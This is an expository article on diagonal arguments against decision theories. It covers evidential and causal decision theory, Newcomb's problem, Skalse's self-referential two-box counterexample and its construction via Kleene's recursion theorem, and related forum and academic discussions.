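# Diagonal arguments against decision theories: problems built to defeat any formal rule of choice

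## What a decision theory is and what it means to formalise one

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose when the result of a choice is uncertain. The orthodox answer is to take the option with the best results on average, weighting each result by its probability. This answer can be made exact in several ways, which disagree about some cases. A diagonal argument can be made against any decision theory stated precisely enough to compute. It describes a choice in which the reward depends on what the theory recommends, so that people who follow the theory earn less than people who do something else. The name comes from a mathematical technique for showing that certain lists can never be complete.

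### Problems and theories

A decision problem consists of options, states (the ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual), a payoff for each option in each state, and whatever the agent knows or believes about the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a stroll.

| | It stays dry | It rains |
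|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | dry, with both hands free | soaked |
| Take the umbrella | dry, but with something to carry | dry, but with something to carry |

To compare the rows, we can give each outcome a number, such as 10 for staying dry with both hands free, 8 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry and 0 for getting soaked. The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, going without the umbrella has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, while taking it is worth 8 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain is 10 per cent, the values are 9 and 8, and the walker should leave it at home. Economists call these numbers utilities. Nearly all the problems that matter here pay in money, and we can safely assume that an agent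 values money in proportion to the amount.

A decision theory is a function that takes a description of a decision problem, along with the agent's beliefs if it needs them, and returns the set of options the agent may choose. It returns a set because options can tie. For example, a coin toss that pays $20 on heads and nothing on tails has the same expected value as a certain $10, so a theory that ranks options by expected value permits either. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, adds that a satisfactory theory must always permit at least one option. Some theories in the literature don't meet this condition.

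The word "problem" is slightly ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters when payoffs depend on how people decide. In *Coherent Care*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, Demski distinguishes the situation as it looks to the agent, which consists of the agent's beliefs and available actions, from the problem as a designer might see it. Demski calls the first a "decision-point" and reserves "decision problem" for the second, which is a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a score and a record of what happened. Such a function can run the procedure on a situation, possibly an imaginary one, and let the output affect the payoffs. This usually happens in the cases that divide decision theorists, but not in the umbrella case, where how a walker decides has no effect on the weather.

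### Evidence and causes

One option dominates another if it has a better outcome in every state. Choosing a dominant option can go badly wrong, even though it seems like the safest thing to do. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she will have had more fun if she didn't study, so not studying dominates studying.

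But studying makes her more likely to pass. In Schwarz's version, she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her without the fun and 5 with it, and failing is worth −8 without the fun and −2 with it. With the probabilities for each option, studying has an expected value of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and not studying has an expected value of 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

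Dominance is therefore a good guide only when the states are independent of the options, either evidentially or causally. The student's choice is both evidence about whether she will pass and a cause of her passing, so the distinction makes no difference in her case. In other cases it does, and the two main decision theories disagree about which kind of independence matters.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each payoff by the probability of the state conditional on the choice. In symbols, the value of an option *a* is

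V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · u(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* given that the agent chooses *a*, and u(*a*, *s*) is the payoff. The agent chooses an option for which V is greatest.

Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with the probability that *s* would obtain if the agent were to do *a*. If the agent has no influence over the states, this is the ordinary probability of *s*, which is the same for every option, however much the choice might reveal about *s*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is motivated by the idea that a good decision should help to produce a good outcome, not merely produce evidence of one.

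### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

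| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose, as Schwarz does, that the agent is 95 per cent confident in the forecast. For an agent who follows EDT, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so the agent takes one box. The predictor does not have to be very good. If the forecast is right with probability *p* whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing is worth more whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005.

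An agent who follows CDT reasons that the money is already either in the box or not. Let *q* be the probability that it is. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the choice. This is dominance again, and here the states are causally independent of the options.

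Supporters of each side find their own argument close to decisive. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers ask us to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent knows the advice without hearing it. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without agreeing. The logical decision theories, a more recent family, evaluate a choice by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure returned it, and they also recommend taking one box.

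For diagonal arguments, how the payoffs come about matters more than who is right about the boxes. Somebody works out a choice in advance and fills the boxes to match.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the notion of ratifiability to this debate. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent supposes that they have settled on it. Under CDT, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable but taking one box is not, because an agent who has settled on one box should expect the million to be there, and could then get $1,000 more by taking both.

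Some problems have no ratifiable option. In Death in Damascus, a man can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, will be waiting in whichever city he is predicted to choose. Whichever city the man settles on, he then has reason to think the other is safer. A theory that permits only ratifiable options permits no option here, which is why Skalse does not count it as satisfactory. Lexical ratificationism, a refinement that the philosopher Andy Egan discusses, avoids this difficulty by permitting unratifiable options when no option is ratifiable.

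### Three senses of "formal"

People who say that no formal decision theory can be right in every case may mean any of three things by "formal".

The weakest is that someone has stated the theory precisely. This is a higher bar than it sounds. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers in the field routinely claim that one theory outperforms another without defining what it is for a theory to perform well, and that they leave the relation between an agent's subjective probabilities and the objective ones unclear. He starts from the definitions of the two theories that are usual in the recent literature, which are short. An agent who follows EDT chooses

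argmax over *a* of E(U | A = *a*),

which is to say an act *a* for which expected utility, given that the agent performs *a*, is as high as possible. An agent who follows CDT chooses

argmax over *a* of E(U(*a*)),

where U(*a*) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to *a*. Sjölander objects that this notation does not show whether the expectations are the agent's own or the true ones. His own definitions therefore add a separate variable for the agent's model of the world, so that the two can differ.

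He also proposes measuring a decision theory's performance by the average utility a population would get if a policy-maker could get everybody to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, assuming accurate beliefs and a good enough predictor, CDT does better than EDT by this measure if switching the population from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the usual sums, that ratio is 0.001. If the probability rises by more than that, EDT does better. One may well prefer a different measure.

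A stricter sense of "formal" requires that a program can compute the theory. Given a description of the problem and, where necessary, the agent's beliefs, the program must finish in a finite number of steps and print the options that the theory permits. A precise theory can fail this test. Suppose you are offered a prize for saying correctly whether some computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. "Give the answer that wins the prize" is a precise rule, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can give the right answer in every such case. Expected value over a finite table with known probabilities passes the test, because calculating it needs only multiplication and addition. Skalse's argument relies on little besides computability. Whoever sets up the problem must be able to work out what the theory permits, and as Skalse remarks, this must presumably be possible if the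 agent can use the theory.

Finally, "formal" can describe a rule that acts on proofs. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that let a machine check whether a proof is correct. The systems that matter here are strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. An agent that follows such a rule has a description of its problem in the system's language. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent chooses *a*, the payoff is *u*", and takes the option with the highest payoff it has proved. If the search has a fixed limit on the length of proofs, the agent is also computable.

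The diagonal argument takes a different form for computable theories and for rules that act on proofs. To defeat a computable theory, the problem's designer only has to run the program, see which choices it permits and fill the boxes accordingly. If the rule acts on proofs, the designer has to work out what the proof system can prove about the agent's own choice, and some true statements about that choice may be unprovable in that system. The comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorems has to be justified in this second case.

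### The diagonal pattern

The diagonal argument behind these problems is older than decision theory. Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that some infinite collections are too large to list. Suppose someone claims to have listed every infinite sequence of yeses and noes. The top left corner of the list might look like this.

| | 1st entry | 2nd entry | 3rd entry | 4th entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
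| Sequence 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Sequence 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Sequence 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Sequence 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |

We can build a new sequence by going down the diagonal, taking the first entry of the first sequence, the second entry of the second, and so on, and changing each "yes" to "no" and each "no" to "yes". The new sequence begins no, yes, no, yes. It differs from sequence 1 in the first entry, from sequence 2 in the second, and in general from the *n*th sequence in the *n*th entry, so it is not on the list. Adding it doesn't help, because the same method applied to the longer list produces another missing sequence.

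If a program can print the list, a slightly longer program can print the flipped sequence by finding the *n*th row, reading its *n*th entry and printing the opposite, for each *n*. So no program can list all the yes/no sequences that programs can print, even though each one is computable on its own.

In a table of each decision theory's answer to each problem, an argument against a single theory needs only one entry. That entry is the theory's answer to a problem whose author first read the answer and then assigned the money to the other option.

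## The problem that pays for choosing against the theory

Skalse's version of such a problem has two boxes, and the agent may take either but not both. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque. Whoever prepared the boxes picked a decision theory T, the target, and worked out what T permits in this very situation. If T permits taking the opaque box, the preparer left it empty. Otherwise, the preparer put $2,000 in it. The agent knows this rule. Each theory T gives a different problem, which we can call D(T). The rule refers to what T permits in a problem that contains the rule, which sounds circular, but let's assume for now that it makes sense.

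Neither box dominates the other, because the opaque box is better if it is full and worse if it is empty. The preparer doesn't need to predict what the agent will do, because the contents depend only on T. Everyone who faces D(T) therefore finds the same amounts in the boxes, whichever theory they follow.

| What T permits | Opaque box contains | Payoff for taking the transparent box | Payoff for taking the opaque box |
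|---|---|---|---|
| only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| only the opaque box | nothing | $1,000 | $0 |
| either box | nothing | $1,000 | $0 |

If T always permits at least one option, these rows cover every possibility. The proof consists of checking that in each row, T permits taking the box with less money.

If T permits only the transparent box, the opaque box contains $2,000. A follower of T then leaves with $1,000, while a follower of a rival theory that permits only the opaque box leaves with $2,000.

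Suppose, for example, that an agent is sure of following EDT but hasn't yet worked out what EDT permits here. Taking the opaque box would show that EDT permits taking it, and so that the box is empty. The agent therefore expects nothing conditional on taking the opaque box and $1,000 conditional on taking the transparent box. So EDT permits only the transparent box, and the agent leaves behind $2,000 in the opaque box.

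Now suppose T permits only the opaque box. The preparer has left it empty, so a follower of T gets nothing, again $1,000 less than someone who takes the transparent box.

Finally, suppose T permits either box. The opaque box is again empty. Let the rival theory permit only the transparent box, so its followers always get $1,000. A follower of T who takes the opaque box with probability *p* gets 1,000 × (1 − *p*) dollars on average. The rival's followers never do worse, and they do better unless *p* is 0. Skalse allows T to permit some values of *p* and forbid others, so a theory that tells its followers to toss a coin also belongs in this row.

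Skalse set out to refute the assumption that there is a decision theory whose followers do at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem. If D(T) is fair, the three cases show that this assumption is false.

### When the theory permits both boxes

The result is weaker for a theory that permits taking either box, because its followers may happen to take the transparent box and lose nothing. The preparer can't fix this by treating ties differently. If the preparer filled the opaque box whenever T permitted either choice, a follower who took the transparent box would get $1,000 while a rival got $2,000, but a follower who took the opaque box would do as well as the rival.

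Skalse's remark about the lucky follower contains a slip. It considers a theory that permits either box and lets its followers take the opaque box with certainty. Skalse says the opaque box then contains $2,000, so a follower who takes it does as well as anybody could. But under the rule of the problem, the opaque box is empty whenever the theory permits taking it.

Skalse probably meant the transparent box. In the proof, *p* is first the probability of taking the opaque box, but a few lines later it is the probability of taking the transparent one, and there Skalse sets aside the case *p* = 1. The remark returns to that case, and it is true if "transparent" replaces "opaque" and $1,000 replaces $2,000. A follower who is certain to take the transparent box gets $1,000, and nobody who faces D(T) can get more. But T would also have permitted this follower to take the empty box, so following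 T does not guarantee doing as well as everyone else, which was Skalse's point.

### Theories that depend on beliefs

Most decision theories need the agent's probabilities as well as a description of the boxes. If a follower of CDT thinks the opaque box is full with probability *q*, taking it is worth 2,000*q* and taking the transparent box is worth 1,000. CDT therefore permits only the opaque box if *q* is above 0.5, only the transparent box if it is below 0.5, and either if it is exactly 0.5. The preparer can't work out what CDT permits without knowing something about *q*.

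Skalse deals with this by building the agent's beliefs into the problem. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent has before learning about the situation. For a theory T and a prior P, the opaque box in the problem D(T, P) contains $2,000 if T does not permit agents with prior P to take that box, and nothing otherwise. The same proof then works, except that its conclusion is about followers of T who have that prior.

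For CDT, the preparer works out which *q* the agent will have when choosing and sets the contents so that the option CDT recommends at that *q* is the worse one. An agent who is 70 per cent sure that the box is full takes it and finds nothing. An agent who is 70 per cent sure that it is empty takes the $1,000 and leaves $2,000 behind. Noticing this and revising *q* doesn't help, because the preparer uses the probability that the agent ends up with.

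*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) contains a similar theorem about beliefs rather than decision theories. An observer, Emma, assigns probabilities to which of *n* opaque boxes another person, Dan, will choose. She becomes convinced that a predictor knows her prior and all her data, and can therefore compute these probabilities. She also believes that the predictor finds the lowest-numbered box to which she gives a probability of at most 1/*n*, and arranges the contents so that taking any other box is a mistake. There must be such a box, because *n* probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be greater than 1/*n*.

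Emma must now assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to Dan choosing badly, which is 90 per cent if there are ten boxes. If she is nearly certain about the predictor, rather than completely certain, the bound is only slightly lower. The theorem doesn't cover a rival who earns more, so it isn't a version of Skalse's result, but the predictor uses the same trick as Skalse's preparer. Both read off somebody's probabilities and put the reward where they are low.

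### Patching the theory

Since D(T) is a single problem, T can be patched with an exception for it. Let T+ be the theory that agrees with T everywhere except in D(T), where it permits only the box with more money. Skalse considers a similar patch for theories that permit both boxes. Followers of T+ do as well as anyone in D(T), but T+ is also a decision theory, so it has its own diagonal problem, D(T+), in which the preparer consults T+ instead of T.

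A very simple theory, T₀, permits only the transparent box in every problem of this kind. In D(T₀) the opaque box contains $2,000, and followers of T₀ get $1,000. T₁ is T₀ with an exception for D(T₀), so its followers get $2,000 there. The exception doesn't cover D(T₁), so T₁ still permits only the transparent box there. The preparer therefore fills the opaque box, and followers of T₁ get $1,000 when they could have had $2,000. We can add another exception to get T₂, whose followers get the $2,000 in D(T₁) but not in D(T₂).

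Each patch improves the theory. T₁ agrees with T₀ in every problem except one, where its followers earn more. If payoffs depend only on what agents choose in the problem at hand, or on what somebody predicts they will choose there, followers of T₁ never earn less than followers of T₀. The same is true of T₂ and T₁, and of every later pair, so no theory in the sequence is the best.

We could try adding all these exceptions at once. Let T∞ permit only the fuller box in D(T₀), D(T₁), D(T₂) and so on. A program can follow this theory, since it can check for the regular pattern that the exceptions form. But D(T∞) is not one of the exceptions, and followers of T∞ get $1,000 there when they could have had $2,000. Similarly, Cantor's list still lacked a sequence after we added the missing one.

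A more ambitious patch uses one general rule: in D(X), for any theory X, work out what X permits and take the box that must then have more money in it. Let U be a theory that contains this rule. Its followers do well in D(T₀) and D(T∞), and in the diagonal problem of any other theory whose verdict they can work out. But in D(U), they have to work out what U permits in D(U). To do that, they have to apply the same rule again, so the calculation never ends.

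We could give the calculation a time limit and have U permit only the transparent box when time runs out. This makes U computable again. The preparer can then run the program until time runs out, see that U permits only the transparent box, and put $2,000 in the opaque one.

### The order of the quantifiers

It's easy to state the result too strongly. In the terms used so far, it is:

For every decision theory T, there is a problem D in which followers of some rival theory R do better than T ensures for its own followers.

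The problem and the rival both depend on T. It is a different claim that a single theory R does better than every other theory in some problem built against that theory, and so deserves to replace them all. Nothing in the proof supports replacing them all with R. R is itself a decision theory, so it has its own diagonal problem, D(R), in which some further theory does better. Similarly, there is no largest whole number, even though every whole number has a larger one.

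Two crude theories are enough to show this. Always Transparent permits only the transparent box, and Always Opaque permits only the opaque one. Each has its own diagonal problem, and we can give both problems to followers of each theory.

| | D(Always Transparent), where the opaque box contains $2,000 | D(Always Opaque), where the opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of Always Transparent | $1,000 | $1,000 |
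| Follower of Always Opaque | $2,000 | $0 |

Each theory beats the other by $1,000 in the problem that targets the other. Over the two problems, a follower of either theory earns $2,000 in total. Always Opaque looks like the better theory in the left-hand column alone and the worse one in the right-hand column alone.

There is also no single problem here that defeats every theory. Once the preparer has finished, one box contains more money than the other, and anyone may take it. As Skalse points out, this means that D(T) is not "unwinnable". Even a lifelong follower of T could take the box with more money, because the contents depend on what T permits and not on who is choosing. That person would not be following T in that choice, unless T permitted both boxes.

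### Where the argument comes from

A version of the argument appeared in 2012 on LessWrong, an internet forum where people had been developing the logical decision theories. Some contributors hoped that timeless decision theory (TDT), one of the first of these, would do at least as well as any other theory in every fair problem. A post called *Problematic Problems for TDT* described a problem with two boxes and another with ten. In both, a being called Omega simulates a follower of TDT before filling the boxes, and followers of other theories can then do better than followers of TDT.

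A commenter replaced TDT in the ten-box problem with an arbitrary theory and suggested, by analogy with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that there might be no best decision theory. Another commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* replied that Omega could read the source code of any theory that fits on a finite machine and design a scenario to break it, and asked what anyone was supposed to learn from particular examples.

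Replacing one theory's name with another's doesn't always produce a problem in which the second theory does worse than a rival, though. *Identity and quining in UDT*, a 2015 post on the same forum, discussed a relative of Newcomb's problem in connection with updateless decision theory (UDT), another of the logical theories. A commenter thought the problem proved that any decision algorithm must lose somewhere. The post's author replied that this depends on which theory the problem names. In the version that names UDT, followers of UDT get $1,000,000 and followers of a second theory get more. But in the version that names the second theory, no rival beats it, because the most anyone can get is $1,000.

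The two-box problem from 2012 has the same limitation. Omega puts $1 million in the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. If we replace TDT with CDT, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and nobody can leave with more than $1,000, which is what followers of CDT get. To argue against every theory, we need a rule like Skalse's, under which the target theory permits taking the box with less money in it, whatever its verdict.

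### What the proof assumes

The argument has four premises:

1. T always permits at least one option.
2. A program can compute T's verdict on D(T).
3. D(T) is admissible, meaning that it is one of the problems by which we may judge decision theories.
4. If followers of a rival theory earn more than followers of T in an admissible problem, this counts against T.

Premise 1 rules out theories that sometimes permit nothing, such as those that permit only ratifiable options. If T permitted neither box in D(T), the preparer would put $2,000 in the opaque box, because T would not permit taking it. A rival could collect the money, but nobody could follow T in this problem, so there would be no follower to compare the rival with. A defender of T could reject the proof by giving up this premise, but would then have to accept that T sometimes offers no guidance.

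Premise 2 allows somebody to prepare the boxes, but the proof by cases doesn't use it. If T had a definite verdict that no program could find, the table would still show what each box should contain, but nobody relying on computation could fill them correctly.

Even the rule "take whichever box has more money in it" has no definite verdict, computable or not, on its own diagonal problem. If the rule permits taking the opaque box, the box is empty, so the rule should not have permitted it. If the rule does not permit taking the opaque box, the box contains $2,000, so the rule should have permitted it.

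Without a restriction like premise 3, the result would be trivial. A problem could give $1,000 to followers of one theory and nothing to everyone else, whatever they choose. In a footnote that cites Skalse, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) say in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that we can't realistically require a decision theory to earn the most in all circumstances, because for any theory there is a problem that rewards people simply for using a different one. In D(T), by contrast, two people who take the same box get the same amount whatever theories they follow. Skalse assumes for the sake of the proof that this makes D(T) fair.

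Their footnote also bears on premise 4, because they propose a more demanding test of when a loss counts against a theory. They are more troubled by a theory whose followers lose money voluntarily, meaning when they could have walked away without losing anything. One practical reason is that other people have an incentive to put such followers in a position to lose money this way.

D(T) does not meet this standard, since nobody pays to take part and the agent can at worst leave with an empty box. The two kinds of loss in D(T) also look quite different. If a theory permits only the opaque box, someone who follows it turns down $1,000 in plain view for a box that the rules imply is empty, and it's hard to see how that could be good advice. If a theory permits only the transparent box, someone who follows it goes home with $1,000, and the only objection is that another person, who took the opaque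 box, went home with $2,000.

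## How a problem can refer to the theory's verdict on that same problem

The contents of the boxes in D(T) depend on what T permits in D(T). Describing the problem in full therefore seems to require T's verdict, but finding that verdict seems to require the full description. If this circle were unavoidable, D(T) would not exist, and the proof by cases would not apply to any problem.

The description only has to state how to work out T's verdict, not the verdict itself. If T is a program, its text is finite, so the description can include that text with an instruction to run it. Let's assume for now that T is computable, so that it always halts.

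Whoever carries out the instruction to run T on this very description needs a copy of the description to give to T. If the description had to contain a complete copy of itself, that copy would need to contain another, and the description would never end.

### How a text can reproduce itself

A text can provide a copy of itself without containing one. Take this instruction:

> Copy out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Copy out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

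Someone who follows the instructions writes down exactly the text they were given, including the quotation. Only half of the text is in quotation marks, and the other half gives the instructions for rebuilding the whole text from the quoted half.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the same trick works for any computation. According to his recursion theorem, for every program *f* that takes two inputs there is a program *e* such that, for every *x*,

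*e*(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*).

We can write a program as if it will receive its own text as input, and the theorem gives us a version that works without that input.

The proof is short. For any program *p* with two inputs, let *s*(*p*) be the program we get by fixing the first input of *p* to be the text of *p* itself. Producing *s*(*p*) is a mechanical piece of editing, which amounts to attaching a quotation of *p* to *p*. Now let *q* be the program that takes *p* and *x* and computes *f*(*s*(*p*), *x*), and let *e* be *s*(*q*). Then

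*e*(*x*) = *q*(*q*, *x*) = *f*(*s*(*q*), *x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*).

So *e* is *q* with its own quotation attached, just as the copying instruction is half a sentence with its own quotation attached.

With this trick, the whole of D(T) fits into a short program.

```
T(description):
    any steps that always end by returning
    a non-empty set of permitted boxes

FILL(description):
    if T(description) includes "opaque":
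        leave the opaque box empty
    otherwise:
        put $2,000 in the opaque box

D(T):
    template = "all the text on this page, with a gap here"
    me = template, with its own quotation put in the gap
    put $1,000 in the transparent box
    FILL(me)
    show the agent the text me
    let the agent take one box
```

After the second line of D(T), the variable "me" holds the full text of the program, including T and FILL. FILL passes this text to T, which returns a set of boxes, and FILL then puts in the money or doesn't. Later the agent runs T on the same text. Neither run needs the other's result, but the same program with the same input returns the same set, so the agent gets the verdict FILL has already responded to.

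### Theories that never give an answer

All of this relies on T finishing. Without a time limit, the theory U never finishes on D(U), because computing its verdict requires computing that same verdict first. FILL runs U first, so it never reaches the line that puts money in the box. A follower of U never gets a recommendation, so there is no advice for a rival to outdo. A theory like this fails the first two premises of the argument, and the proof by cases doesn't apply to it.

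If T halts on D(T) and permits something, the proof applies and T permits the box with less money. So a program that never permits the worse box must either run forever on its own diagonal problem or return an empty set.

Turing's proof that no program decides halting leaves the same two possibilities. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program, and an input for it, and reports whether that program will eventually stop on that input. We can then write a program C that takes the text of a program *p* and uses H to check whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. C loops for ever if H answers "it stops", and stops if H answers "it runs for ever". If we run C on its own text, whichever answer H gives about that run is wrong.

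| | Turing's proof | The diagonal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Program under attack | H | T |
| What it reads | the text of C | the text of D(T) |
| What reacts to its output | C, which does the opposite | FILL, which makes a permitted box the worse one |
| If it always gives an answer | it is wrong about C | it permits the box with less money |
| If it never gives a bad answer | it runs for ever on C | it runs for ever on D(T), or permits nothing |

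An outsider can sometimes work out an answer that the program can't return. If H never returns an answer, C waits forever and so never stops. Similarly, if T never returns an answer, FILL never puts any money in the opaque box. Someone who notices this can take the transparent box and get $1,000, the most anyone can get.

Working out that a simulated agent is stuck can lead to a contradiction. In the comments under *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the post's author considered what would happen in the ten-box problem if Omega simulated a follower of CDT and the simulated agent got stuck trying to simulate itself. Omega might prove that it was stuck, conclude that it would take each box with probability zero, and put the million in box 1. But a real follower of CDT could work this out and take box 1. The simulated agent should then have done the same, which contradicts the proof that it was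 stuck.

The puzzle disappears once we specify which program CDT is. If that program gets stuck in the simulation, it also gets stuck in the real room, and a person who notices the loop from outside and takes box 1 is using a different program. If the program includes a check that catches the loop, it doesn't get stuck, and Omega can run it to the end and see its choice. Turing's theorem implies that no such check catches every loop.

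### Does the simulation need another simulation?

The 2012 post words its problems differently from Skalse. Omega, who is always truthful, announces that before the agent entered the room, it simulated "this problem" as presented to an agent running TDT. Some commenters thought this was impossible because Omega must also have told the truth to the simulated agent, which would require an earlier simulation, and another before that. Another commenter complained that the English wording doesn't establish that the problem has a solution, and pointed out that Gödel had to construct self-referential sentences rather than assume they existed. The commenter was right to ask for a construction, and Kleene's theorem provides one.

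The regress would be real if each run of the problem had to include a complete earlier run. A run of *n* steps would then contain another run of *n* steps plus at least one step of its own, so *n* would be at least *n* + 1, which is impossible for any finite number.

But Omega doesn't need a complete run. It only has to give the simulated agent the announcement, and as one commenter in the thread remarked, it can stop the simulation once the agent has chosen a box. Nobody opens the simulated boxes, so Omega doesn't have to work out their contents, and the inner run needs no simulation of its own. Another commenter pointed out that nobody tells the agent its own output in advance, so both the simulated agent and the real one can finish in finite time. They offered to prove this by writing a program for Omega and the room if someone supplied a program for the agent.

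It matters that the agent doesn't get the result in advance. Suppose we replace the opaque box with a glass one, so that its contents are part of T's input, and suppose T permits taking whichever box visibly contains more. T then permits taking the glass box exactly when it is full, but the rule requires it to be full exactly when T doesn't permit taking it, so nobody can prepare it correctly. This version is viciously circular, and using quotation to construct the self-reference can't fix it.

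Omega tells the simulated agent that a simulation has already taken place, which is false. A commenter noted that if Omega may lie to simulations, an agent can't rely on the announcement unless it knows it isn't a simulation. Someone else suggested that Omega instead say that either it has already run the simulation or the listener is the simulation. This is true for both the simulated and the real agent, and it requires only one simulation.

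Skalse's version avoids the difficulty because the preparer works out what T permits in a described situation, much as an accountant might work out what the tax code requires of an imaginary taxpayer. This involves no simulated person who could be misled.

The objection also proves too much. As one of the people who raised it realised, it would seem to rule out Newcomb's problem as well. Somebody replied that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its forecast. This is true but only helps if the predictor has some method other than simulation, and the argument about finite runs shows that a simulating predictor is possible anyway.

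### Agents who know every consequence

A follower of T who reads the description of D(T) can in principle deduce what is in the opaque box, because the description includes T. Decision theorists usually assume that an ideal agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent would know its own choice before making it.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, show that this assumption leads to a contradiction in a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses the certain option, and 0 otherwise. These are the payoffs in D(T), in units of $2,000, with the agent's program in place of T.

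Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows the value of both options and takes the better one. If it knows that it will take the certain option, it knows that the other option is worth 1, so it takes the other option. If it knows that it will take the other option, it knows that this option is worth 0, so it takes the certain one. Either way, it does something different from what it knew it would do. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no agent can comply with standard Bayesian decision theory in this problem.

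A computable T avoids the contradiction because it isn't logically omniscient. It has to return an answer before it has derived everything that follows from the problem's description, since its own answer is one of the things that follow.

### When the theory needs more time than the preparer has

The preparer may have T's program but not enough time to run it. Suppose T takes a million steps to reach a verdict on D(T), and the preparer's computer can run only half a million before the agent arrives. Reading the program may provide a shortcut. If its first line permits only the transparent box in any problem that mentions T, the preparer doesn't need to run the rest. But no shortcut of this kind works for every program.

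T can exploit the preparer's limit. Suppose the preparer runs T for half a million steps and leaves the opaque box empty if there is no verdict by then. T can use the first part of its million steps to run the preparer's program to the end. The result is that the opaque box is empty, so T permits only the transparent box, and its followers get $1,000, the most anyone can get here. There is no endless loop because the preparer's program stops at its limit. If the preparer has two million steps instead, T can't run the preparer's program to the end. Suppose T then defaults to the transparent box. The preparer learns this from running T and puts $2,000 in the opaque box.

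A diagonal problem only works if the preparer has at least about as much computing time as the theory. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a theorem about learning that depends on the same comparison. Their agent faces a series of decisions and considers a set of hypotheses. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall far enough short of the promises.

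If the agent needs no more computing time than the hypotheses may use, one hypothesis can run the agent's program in each round to find its choice, recommend something else and promise the highest possible reward. The agent never tests this hypothesis, because it never does what the hypothesis recommends. It therefore violates the requirement, provided there are infinitely many rounds in which it has at least two options and expects less than the maximum. To meet the requirement, the agent has to use more time than the hypotheses do. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that needs more time only by a factor that grows as slowly as we like.

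We also have to count the time limit as part of the theory. In an exchange in the 2012 thread, the original poster suggested a trick for the ten-box problem, in which Omega puts the million in the box that the simulated agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. The agent starts computing the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, intending to take box 1 if it is even and box 2 if it is odd. If time runs out, it picks one of those two boxes at random. Omega has unlimited computing power, so the simulated agent reaches the digit and takes the box it indicates, and Omega puts the million in the other. The real agent runs out of time, picks at random and wins half the time, whereas the original analysis gave it only a 10 per cent chance.

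The author thought this was cheating. A commenter replied that if X is a strategy one can stop at any time, then X stopped after time *t* is a separate algorithm for each *t*, and Omega should simulate the one the agent is using. For some values of *t*, the simulated agent doesn't reach the digit either, so it takes only boxes 1 and 2, equally often. Omega then puts the million in box 3, and the agent gets nothing.

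### Programs that play against each other

Game theorists were thinking of players as programs well before the 2012 thread. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) complained that for some games one could easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be right. In the second part of the essay, Binmore (1988) explored what modelling "rational players" as computing machines involves. Oesterheld and colleagues count him among the few who have connected limits on computation with paradoxes of self-reference in games.

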